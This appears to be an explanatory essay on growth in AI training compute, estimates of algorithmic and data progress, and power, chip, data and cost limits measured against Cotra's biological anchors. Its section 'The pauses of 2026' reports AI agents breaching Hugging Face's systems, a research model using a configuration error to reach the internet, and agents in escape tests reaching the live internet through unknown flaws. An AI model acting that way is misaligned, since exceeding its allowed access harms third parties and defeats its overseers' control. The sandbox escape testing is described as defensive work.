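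AlphaGo Zero was an early case of the same difficulty. Epoch AI had a good reason to leave it out of the trend in 2024, since few other systems used most of their compute to generate experience. That reason weakens as language model developers use more of their compute this way. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others said in early 2025 that they could keep scaling up reinforcement learning at their current rate for only one or two years before reaching the limits of their hardware. The compute they used for reinforcement learning must therefore have been growing much faster than their total compute, from a small base.

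Developers now also use more compute after training. A "reasoning" model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, so the same trained model can do better on a hard problem when given more compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models that do not reason in this way have improved by only 6 points a year, a difference that could not be seen from training compute alone.

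Demand for this kind of compute is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while overall computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* includes an estimate from May 2026 that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. Chips that serve customers are not available for training, though companies can move some of them between the two uses.

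Partly for these reasons, researchers have started to track companies as well as models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These totals include reinforcement learning and failed experiments, which the record of individual training runs mostly misses. But they also include the cost of answering users' questions, so they cannot replace that record.

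### The missing figure for 2026

Developers also disclose less than they used to, which most affects estimates for the largest runs. OpenAI disclosed GPT-3's parameter count and training data, but not GPT-4's. "The largest known run" now means the largest run whose developer revealed enough for an estimate. A larger run may already have passed Grok 4, the current record holder, without outsiders being able to tell.

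Epoch AI's list of recent work, which runs to early December 2026, contains no estimate for a frontier training run from that year. If the compute used in the largest run has grown by a factor of four to five a year since Grok 4, it should now be between 3e27 and 5e27 FLOP. Informal online guesses for the largest models of 2026 are lower, at a little over 1e27 FLOP, but they depend on assumptions about model sizes, which nobody has disclosed.

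The hardware for a run on the trend line does exist. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which performs about 1e15 FLOP/s. At a third of peak speed for a hundred days, the whole site would perform

1.5e6 chips × 1e15 FLOP/s × 0.33 × 8.6e6 s ≈ 4e27 FLOP

This assumes that the owner gives the entire site to one run for more than three months, leaving no chips for customers or other research. We can't tell from the growth rate of five times a year whether anyone has done so, because Epoch AI fits that rate to all the data since 2020. A slowdown in the most recent year would hardly change it, especially if the largest new runs are missing from the data.

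## How much better algorithms reduce the compute needed

The FLOP total of the largest training run of 2026 would understate how far AI training has come since 2020, because models now need fewer operations to reach the same performance. Researchers measure this improvement by choosing a fixed level of performance, such as a test score, and tracking how much training compute a model needs to reach it. If one model needs 1e24 FLOP and a model released a year later needs a third of that, methods have improved threefold in a year. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, though most of their measurements also include gains from better training data.

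Suppose the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold each year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of three. If this year's run uses 5e26 FLOP, next year's uses 2.5e27 FLOP but performs as well as a 7.5e27 FLOP run would have with this year's algorithms. Effective compute, which combines both gains, grows by a factor of 15 a year. This is 1.18 orders of magnitude, with 0.70 from compute and 0.48 from algorithms. A gap of five orders of magnitude would take about seven years to close with more compute alone and just over four years with both.

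This calculation assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. It also assumes that methods would keep improving at the same rate if compute stopped growing. There is evidence against both assumptions.

### From image classifiers to language models

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used public code to retrain image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019. They counted the FLOP each needed to match AlexNet, whose top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of photographs. The best, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required halved about every 16 months, or fell by a factor of 1.7 a year. EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes through the photographs, and each pass took half the compute.

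The estimated gain depends on small choices, such as when to stop training. AlexNet was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its designers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30 times instead of 44. Progress was faster in some other tasks. VentureBeat's *OpenAI begins publicly tracking AI model efficiency* reports that DeepMind's AlphaZero matched an improved version of AlphaGo Zero with an eighth of the compute a year later. A retrained OpenAI Five beat the original at Dota 2 with a fifth of the compute after three months. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* concludes only that, in tasks that had attracted a lot of recent investment, better algorithms had contributed more than Moore's law, which would have cut costs by a factor of 11 over the seven years.

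Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress* explains that the apparent gain from better algorithms also depends on the target level of performance. The gain looks small when the target is easy, because an early model can reach it with a modest increase in compute. When the target is hard, better algorithms seem to explain almost all of the improvement, because the early model might need an enormous amount of compute to reach it.

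Language models are harder to compare because nobody has retrained them all. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, instead collected published results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predicted text from Wikipedia or an older collection called Penn Treebank. They then fitted a version of DeepMind's scaling equation in which parameters and training tokens become more useful every year:

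loss = A/(N × e^(pt))^a + B/(D × e^(qt))^b

Here t is the number of years since a base year, and p and q are the rates at which parameters (N) and tokens (D) become more useful. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a given loss falls at a rate of p + q.

In the best fit, the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction each year, usually rounded to threefold, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. A later analysis with updated data widened the yearly range to between 1.5 and 64.

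The central estimate, compounded from 2014 to 2023, implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. But no pair of models in the data shows a gain close to 22,000-fold, and Ho and colleagues warned that the total was an extrapolation. The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any time. If the developers with the most compute also had the best methods, the equation cannot reliably separate the effects of compute and better methods. Anson Ho, the lead author, later called this a potentially devastating criticism, because correcting for it could make the estimated rate of improvement up to nine times slower.

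### Frontier progress and catch-up

Ho later worked with a different group on a broader measure of performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The method works because many models took several of the same tests, so a hard test and an easy one can be linked through the models that took both.

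To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute, the researchers first estimated how much capability increases with compute alone. They used three families of models from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), since the models within a family differ mainly in size. On average, ten times as much compute added 0.39 units of capability. Among leading models, better methods added about 0.30 units a year at constant compute. Dividing 0.30 by 0.39 gives a yearly improvement equivalent to 0.77 orders of magnitude of compute, or about sixfold.

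That estimate depends on just twelve models. LLaMA and LLaMA 2 give improvements of fivefold and fourfold a year, while LLaMA 3.1 gives twentyfold, because extra compute seemed to add less capability in that family, so algorithms had to account for more of the overall progress. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. When the researchers instead looked at the models with the best methods for their compute, rather than the most capable models, their central estimate was ninefold.

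The highest estimates are for a slightly different measure, catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls after someone has built it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measured it for models released from 2023 to 2025. For each of several capability levels, Scher found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model and drew a line through them. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line and 57 on a weighted average of the lines.

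The lines range from a twofold to a 30,000-fold improvement a year. Grok 3 set the starting point for the steepest one, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less compute, according to the estimates. That line is so steep because xAI had used a lot of compute, not because training methods improved that much in a week. Scher later removed Grok 3 and another large model, which lowered the average to 44 but left the median at 16. A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba also supports a high rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B seven and a half months later with about a tenth of the compute, equivalent to a fortyfold improvement a year. Scher's overall estimate is twentyfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

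| Study | What it measured | Improvement per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | 0.2 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | about 3 times | 0.5 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined test scores, leading models | about 6 times | 0.8 |
| MIRI | Matching earlier models' test scores, 2023–2025 | 16 to 57 times | 1.2 to 1.8 |

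Physical compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, so algorithms account for either a minor part of the growth in effective compute or most of it, depending on which study is used.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, could explain part of the difference between the last two rows. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of a model called BERT and took 3% as much compute to train. Measured as catch-up, that is a more than thirtyfold improvement. But somebody had to train BERT first, so distillation didn't reduce the compute needed to reach that level for the first time. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models in 2025, while Scher included them because later developers can use earlier models this way. However, Scher notes that Ho and colleagues got similar results in a separate analysis that included distilled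 models, so distillation may explain little of the gap.

Recent models also gain from training after the text-prediction stage, and the 2024 study left out this later training. Reasoning models spend extra compute on every answer, which makes their training look more efficient than it is. Developers may also train models to do well on popular tests, a concern that led Cotra to lower her estimate of algorithmic progress.

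Forecasting when transformative AI will first appear requires the frontier rate. Catch-up rates matter more for how soon other developers could build a similar system. Forecasters therefore can't simply add Scher's 1.2 to 1.8 orders of magnitude to the growth in physical compute.

### Why one multiplier may not work at every scale

The estimates for language models all come from comparing models that developers had already trained. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead trained small language models with and without particular innovations. They started with the LSTM, a leading language model design before 2017. They compared it with the transformer, which nearly all large language models now use, and with later refinements to the transformer.

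At small scale, the tested changes together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7, so some of the improvements overlapped. Adding published estimates for changes that could not be tested, such as better data, raised the total to about 76, still far below 22,000.

The explanation they found is that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a higher level, it needed 29 times as much. The avoidable part of each model's error falls as a power of compute, and it falls faster for the transformer. If that error shrinks in proportion to C^(−a) for the old design and C^(−b) for the new one, with b larger than a, then

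compute saved by the new design = constant × C^(1 − a/b)

where C is the compute the old design would use. If a and b were equal, the saving would be the same at every scale. The growth rates that Gundlach and colleagues report imply an exponent of about 0.35, so each tenfold increase in compute makes the transformer's advantage about 2.2 times larger.

They extrapolated this to 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical run for a notable model in 2023, and got a total gain of about 3,400, or a factor of 2.1 a year since 2012. That total is the product of 352 from the switch to transformers, 3.7 from adopting Chinchilla's balance between parameters and data, and 2.6 from everything else. A developer who never used more than 1e16 FLOP might have gained only a factor of 20 over about a decade, less than the 32 that Moore's law would have provided.

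The LSTM experiments stopped below 1e17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure assumes that the same trend continues for another five orders of magnitude. Researchers also stopped refining LSTMs years ago, and better settings might narrow the gap. The experiments are good evidence that savings can grow with scale, but the factor of 352 is much less certain.

If savings grow with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method researchers use as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who adopts a mixture-of-experts transformer and then only makes it bigger each year. The developer's algorithms appear to improve by 63% a year if the baseline is an LSTM, but not if it is an ordinary transformer, because the compute saving over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two.

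Cotra's compute requirement assumes the methods of 2020, when transformers were already standard, so their growing advantage over LSTMs does not reduce it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the other changes up to 2023 reduced the compute needed by a factor of about ten, and some of those changes came before 2020. Forecasts based on biological anchors could therefore count some progress twice if they combine growth in physical compute with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, estimated from data that goes back to LSTMs.

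A more direct comparison with 2020 suggests a higher rate than this accounting does. Ho's essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, points out that gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and does much better on MMLU, a large test of academic knowledge. From the way MMLU scores rise with compute, Ho estimates an improvement of two to five times a year, or 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude over five years. But the estimate relies on a single test, and gpt-oss-20b may have learned partly from a larger model.

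### Better data

Ho estimates overall progress at about tenfold a year, including the later stages of training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. He treats this number as a rough guess and doubts that algorithms alone could be responsible. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, have fairly similar designs, but they came out almost six years apart, which at tenfold a year implies about a million-fold gain in efficiency.

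Beren Millidge argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that much of the gain comes from training on better text. Developers used to train on lightly filtered web pages. They now select and rewrite text, generate more of it with other models, and spend billions of dollars a year on data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured how much newer training methods and newer text each reduce the compute needed. They took a published training method and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models with different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At 1e19 FLOP, the newest text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, while the newest method reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 text was about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025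 collection drew on a much larger part of the web and used a classifier trained to pick out the text that would help a model most.

The new method and text together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 44-fold, which overstates progress here too. The low total does not refute the higher estimates, because the largest of these runs used more than seven orders of magnitude less compute than Grok 4. Small models may also benefit more from careful filtering, since they have less room for useless text. At the frontier, a developer who filters too strictly runs out of text and has to repeat it.

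Progress from better data could run out sooner than progress from better algorithms. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared were selected from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much developers can improve their selection from a fixed archive. Text written by models might extend the supply, but Patel and Han did not test this.

### Whether compute produces the algorithms

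Finding an innovation usually takes experiments, even if the innovation saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argued that without cheaper compute, most of the ideas would never have appeared, because researchers find them through far more trial and error than their papers describe. Retraining old models cannot test this, because it measures how much compute a new method saves, not how much was used to discover it.

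Experiments also have to be large. Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas can look bad at small scale but work at large scale. Training GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have achieved little, so a researcher who tested the idea then might have dropped it.

Methods also improve for reasons other than more compute. Private investment in AI companies rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and much of that paid for researchers. Ho also notes that models have recently improved a good deal without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than savings that depend on scale. So a halt in compute growth would probably slow algorithmic progress without stopping it. A forecast in which physical compute levels off but algorithms keep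 improving threefold a year overestimates later progress.

AI systems could weaken this link by doing more of the research. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that many past improvements in training data look like ones an automated researcher could find by training small models on different text and comparing the results. Automation would help less with ideas that can only be shown to work in very large runs.

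Measurements of progress do not yet show how much AI systems contribute. In their 2025 study, Ho and colleagues built a statistical test for sudden accelerations, partly to detect the effects of automated research. They applied it to past models and found that capability growth almost doubled in about April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Reasoning models, which appeared a few months later, are a likelier cause than automation. The test also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. Even a real acceleration in test scores would not show whether people or AI systems had found the better methods.

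### Abilities that no amount of the old compute would buy

Effective compute measures each improvement by how much compute older methods would have needed to get the same result. But sometimes an old design stops improving below the target, however large it gets, and the saving from a new design that reaches the target is then infinite or undefined. Hernandez and Brown thought that new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than the efficiency gains they could measure.

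Some innovations make larger runs possible without making small ones more efficient. As a network grows, training can become unstable or run out of memory. Patel and Han think recent work on model design was valuable mainly because it removed such obstacles, a benefit their small experiments could hardly detect. Other methods, such as FlashAttention, save time and energy without changing the number of operations, so measurements based on FLOP miss these savings.

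Efficiency gains on different tasks also cannot be multiplied together. If one method makes a model ten times more efficient at translation one year, and another makes it ten times more efficient at arithmetic the next, the model has not become a hundred times more efficient at either.

The biological anchors are hardest to apply if transformative AI depends on an ability that the methods of 2020 could never have produced, such as learning an unfamiliar job as quickly as a person does. In that case, no quantity of 2020-equivalent FLOP corresponds to the arrival of transformative AI. Effective compute could pass every anchor without producing the ability, or a new method could produce it while effective compute was still well below them.

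## How many orders of magnitude remain, and how many can still be bought

Grok 4 still has the highest published estimate of training compute, at about 5e26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. That is about 4.3 orders of magnitude below 1e31 FLOP, Cotra's median for a brain-sized network with a short horizon.

Her requirements assume 2020 algorithms, so improvements between 2020 and 2025 have closed part of the gap. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, one FLOP in 2025 achieves as much as 3^5, or about 240, did in 2020. That gain is 2.4 orders of magnitude, which reduces the gap from 4.3 orders to 1.9. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, the gain is 3.9 orders and the remaining gap is 0.4.

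| Hypothesis | Median requirement | Orders of magnitude above Grok 4 | After five years of threefold gains | After five years of sixfold gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor, with Cotra's additions | 1e28 FLOP | 1.3 | passed by 1.1 | passed by 2.6 |
| Short horizon | 1e31 FLOP | 4.3 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Genome anchor | 3e33 FLOP | 6.8 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 FLOP | 7.8 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
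| Long horizon | 1e38 FLOP | 11.3 | 8.9 | 7.4 |
| Evolution anchor | 1e41 FLOP | 14.3 | 11.9 | 10.4 |

Switching between the two rates of algorithmic progress changes every distance by 1.5 orders of magnitude, whereas switching between hypotheses can change a distance by thirteen. Each hypothesis also has a wide spread around its median. The requirement is therefore by far the largest uncertainty, and more precise measurements of training runs or algorithms would do little to reduce it.

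The starting point matters least. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov (2026) guesses that the largest models of 2026 took 1.3e27 FLOP to pretrain (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text). That would shorten the physical distances by 0.4 orders of magnitude. If we also count a sixth year of algorithmic progress, effective compute would now be one order of magnitude below the short-horizon median if algorithms improved threefold a year, and almost one order above it if they improved sixfold.

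### The 2024 estimate for 2030

How much of the remaining distance developers can cover depends on what they can build and pay for. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated that the largest technically feasible training run by the end of the decade would use about 2e29 FLOP. That is about as large a multiple of GPT-4's training compute as GPT-4's was of GPT-2's. The estimate mostly set aside whether anyone would pay for such a run.

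A run of that size would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4, or 2.6 orders of magnitude more. If the largest run grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, it will reach that size in the spring of 2029, or in late 2029 if it grows fourfold a year.

Epoch AI worked out a separate limit for each of the main inputs, assuming that a run lasts between two and nine months.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 | Orders of magnitude above Grok 4 |
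|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP | 1.3 to 2.8 |
| Power across several sites | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP | 1.6 to 3.6 |
| Chip production | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP | 2.3 to 4.0 |
| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP | 2.1 to 5.6 |
| Delays between chips | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP | 3.8 to 5.3 |

Even the top of the highest range is well below the genome anchor's 3e33 FLOP. For that requirement and every larger one, better algorithms have to close most of the remaining gap.

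### Power

Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Its calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that took 4e25 FLOP to train on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needs up to 1,700 watts, including its share of networking and cooling, so the run needed about 27 megawatts.

A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but it should need only about 200 times as much power, or about 6 gigawatts instead of 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected chips in 2030 to do four times as much computation per watt, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long.

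American power stations generate 477 gigawatts on average, so 6 gigawatts is only about 1% of the country's output. Getting that much to one place is harder. Even an aluminium smelter uses only about 1 gigawatt. Epoch AI thought that a single campus could have up to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and that a training run needing more would have to be spread across several sites.

Distance alone would not prevent this. Data centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre would need 110 milliseconds to exchange their results after each step, which allows 240 million steps in 300 days. With large enough steps, a run of about 6e31 FLOP would fit in that time. The connections would also have to carry a huge amount of data, but extra fibre costs little compared with the chips.

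To estimate the power available across sites, Epoch AI projected that American data centres would have 90 gigawatts of capacity in 2030 and that uses other than AI would take 60. Of the remaining 30, the largest company might control a third and put 80% of its share into one run. That comes to about 8 gigawatts, with a range from 2 to 45.

Construction since then has kept up with this projection. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest sites are now approaching one gigawatt, and Epoch AI finds that developers can build a site that size in about two years. If the doubling continues, the record will pass 6 gigawatts in late 2028.

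The assumption that one run will get 80% of a company's capacity looks less safe. Epoch AI later found that training, experiments and serving customers each used roughly a third of AI's power. If the largest run gets a third of its owner's capacity instead, the 8 gigawatts fall to just over 3, a reduction of 0.4 orders of magnitude.

A company can pay for its own gas or solar plants, which take less than two years to build. Epoch AI estimated that supplying power would add about 40% to the cost of the chips by 2030. Expanding the grid takes longer. New transmission lines take about ten years, and new power plants in the United States have recently waited an average of five years for a connection.

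After 2030, chip efficiency becomes a much harder limit. At the efficiency Epoch AI expects for 2030, a run of 1e31 FLOP would need about 300 gigawatts, well over half of what the United States generates. A run of 3e33 FLOP would need 90,000 gigawatts, nearly 200 times American output. Computation per watt has improved by about 28% a year, or one order of magnitude every nine years. At that rate, the whole American power supply could not support the larger run until about 2050.

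Lower precision has sped up improvements in energy efficiency. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the computation per watt, but developers can't repeat that step many times. Some chips already work with 4-bit numbers, which can take only sixteen values.

### Chips

Epoch AI estimates that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would take almost 20 million H100-equivalent chips. Since one developer might get about a fifth of the world's supply, factories would have to produce closer to 100 million. At the time of the estimate, Epoch AI expected Nvidia to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024.

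Chip production was limited by shortages of fast memory and of the packaging that mounts it next to the processor. Silicon was not scarce, since H100s used only about 5% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. Epoch AI projected that production would grow by 30% to 100% a year. Each chip would also improve, and the middle of the range allowed a training run of 9e29 FLOP.

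Production has grown quickly since. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed AI chips with as much computing power as 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. That is about as much computing power as Nvidia's expected H100 shipments for all of 2024.

But the world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than training compute. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since, while training compute grows fivefold a year. Longer runs explain some of the difference. Their length increases 1.4-fold a year, which together with the growth in chip sales would raise training compute 3.5-fold a year. Most of the remaining factor of 1.4 has to come from the largest runs using a growing share of the world's chips.

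Neither of these can continue for long. Epoch AI warns that total growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers compensate with more chips. Developers still have some room to take a larger share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of it at the end of 2025, for all purposes. A developer that went from that share to 50% would get a one-time gain of about a factor of four, or 0.6 orders of magnitude. After that, the largest run could grow only as fast as the chip supply. At the present rate, that is 0.4 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.7, and a shortage of money could slow it further.

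### Data and delays

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the public web held about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, roughly 30 times as much as the largest training sets then in use. Under Chinchilla's rule, 30 times the text calls for a model 30 times larger, and training it takes 900 times the compute, or up to 8e28 FLOP. Pictures and video would add to this by an unknown amount. Epoch AI's guesses for how many tokens of text one picture is worth ran from 2 to 290, which is a large part of why the data limit has the widest range in the table.

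Models could also write their own training text. Epoch AI calculated that generating enough good text for a new model might take about as much compute as training it, doubling the total compute needed. Generated text is most promising in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and discard bad ones.

Nesov is more pessimistic about data. He assumes 200 trillion usable tokens, perhaps half of them text, and points out that sparse models need several times more data per active parameter than ordinary ones. His model for 2026 needs 160 trillion tokens, just within the supply. His model for 2028, trained with 2e28 FLOP, would ideally train on 900 trillion.

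Developers can cover some of the shortfall by repeating text. A 2025 essay, *Slowdown After 2028*, cites an experiment in which training on the same text about five times worked nearly as well as training on five times as much new text. One commenter suspected that this would not hold for today's training sets, which are far larger and may already contain many explanations of the same things.

A shortage of fresh data makes each FLOP less useful but doesn't stop a run. Nesov's 2028 model uses 15 times as much compute as his 2026 model, and greater sparsity should double the benefit to 30 times. He thinks the shortage might reduce that to about 20. It would be far worse at 1e31 FLOP. Even an ordinary network trained on 20 tokens per parameter would need about 6e15 tokens for a run that size, thirty times Nesov's figure for the supply.

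The last technical limit is the time chips spend waiting for each other. A network's layers must run in order, and the chips that share a layer must exchange results before the next layer can start. Training also processes data in batches and updates the network's parameters after each one. So however many chips a developer has, a run takes at least the minimum time for one batch multiplied by the number of batches. Larger batches reduce the number needed, but past a certain size, enlarging a batch adds little to what the network learns from it.

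Epoch AI put this limit at 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP, far enough above the other limits that it should not matter before 2030. The estimate assumed servers that link eight chips directly, and Epoch AI noted that linking more chips would shorten the delays. Nvidia's current racks link 72, so the limit is probably higher now. It would still have to be much higher before anyone could train a model with 3e33 FLOP in less than a year.

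### Money

According to *Slowdown After 2028*, a system of 100,000 H100s, which could train the leading models of early 2025, cost $4 to $5 billion. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, planned for 2026 with 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips, costs $22 to $28 billion and could perform about 4e27 FLOP in three and a half months. If the cost keeps rising at that pace, the largest system will cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The essay calls $140 billion "borderline plausible" and says anyone is unlikely to pay $770 billion unless AI has become far more useful by then.

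Those figures assume that computing power grows 3.55-fold a year, so staying on the measured fivefold trend would cost more. Four years of fivefold growth from Abilene lead to a run of 2.5e30 FLOP in 2030, 625 times as much compute. If the compute that a dollar buys keeps growing 1.49-fold a year, each dollar will buy 4.9 times as much by then:

$25 billion × 625 ÷ 4.9 ≈ $3.2 trillion

Using the system for nine months instead of three and a half would reduce this to about $1.2 trillion. World output is somewhat over $100 trillion a year, so one training system would cost between 1% and 3% of it. The true cost could be higher, because Epoch AI lists Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle at $35 billion for computing power equal to 700,000 H100s, about twice the price per unit of compute assumed here.

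A run of 2e29 FLOP is much more affordable, since by the same calculation its system would cost about $250 billion, or $100 billion if the run lasted nine months. Companies are already spending on a comparable scale. Anthropic now spends almost $40 billion a year on compute. Two more years of fourfold annual growth would bring that to $640 billion, so the growth has to slow soon unless revenue rises almost as fast.

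Epoch AI argues that investors might spend more because the world pays workers about $60 trillion a year. If AI could do a large part of their work, spending trillions on computers to capture some of that money would make economic sense. The spending limit therefore depends on how useful AI becomes before developers reach it. A forecaster who expects transformative AI at 1e30 FLOP should also expect investors to see good evidence of it on the way, while one who thinks it needs 1e38 FLOP has less reason to expect investment to continue.

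Developers may also choose not to do the largest training run they can afford. Transformer reports that Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any model before it but did not seem much better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Developers have been putting a lot of compute into experiments to make sure a method works before committing to an expensive run.

When budgets stop growing, training compute can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper. *Slowdown After 2028* takes this rate to be 1.4-fold a year, or 0.15 orders of magnitude, so repeating the growth from 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years.

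Commenters on the essay expected a milder slowdown. One started from the supply of chips instead of budgets and assumed that factories keep expanding by about 1.3-fold a year and chips improve by 1.2-fold, so compute still grows 1.56-fold a year, or 0.19 orders of magnitude. Another pointed out that Nvidia's large profits would shrink in a slow market, which could make data centres 30% to 60% cheaper. The author replied that this saving would happen only once and would equal less than three years of growth at the slower rate.

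Nesov's newer figures also include a slowdown. He estimates the power available to each of the largest AI companies and assumes that roughly a third of it goes into pretraining one model for three months. On these assumptions, the largest pretraining run grows almost fourfold a year, from 1.3e27 FLOP in 2026 to 8e28 in 2029, and then only about 1.7-fold a year, to 2.2e29 in 2031. That is about a year later than Epoch AI's estimate reaches 2e29, but Nesov's figures leave out reinforcement learning, which would add to the total.

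These estimates all put the slowdown between 2028 and 2030, but they differ more on its size. AI progress would probably slow later. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected that if compute growth fell sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers take time to make good use of the hardware they already have.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers can also slow down on purpose, as OpenAI did in 2026. In July its AI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then stopped some work with its most advanced models and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards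 on smaller ones, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI wrote that tightening security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on October 1 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The company said some of them had reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI fixed those flaws, but the result makes further incidents and pauses plausible.

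The two pauses with a stated length add up to 25 days. At 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, stopping growth for that long would lose about 0.05 orders of magnitude, a small fraction of the uncertainty in any row of the first table. The real loss is probably smaller, because builders kept working on data centres and OpenAI could resume with at least as many chips as before.

A long halt across the whole industry would be different, especially if it led investors to cancel new data centres. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation, a change in investor sentiment, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons growth could depart from its trend before 2030.

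### What is within reach

If the largest training run reaches 2e29 FLOP in 2030, in line with Epoch AI's estimate, ten years of algorithmic progress since 2020 would make its effective compute much higher. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year over that decade, it adds 4.8 orders of magnitude, bringing effective compute to about 1e34 FLOP. Sixfold annual growth adds 7.8, for a total of about 1e37 FLOP.

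| Hypothesis | Median requirement | In 2030, with threefold gains | In 2030, with sixfold gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1e31 FLOP | passed by 3.1 | passed by 6.1 |
| Genome anchor | 3e33 FLOP | passed by 0.6 | passed by 3.6 |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 FLOP | 0.4 short | passed by 2.6 |
| Long horizon | 1e38 FLOP | 3.9 short | 0.9 short |
| Evolution anchor | 1e41 FLOP | 6.9 short | 3.9 short |

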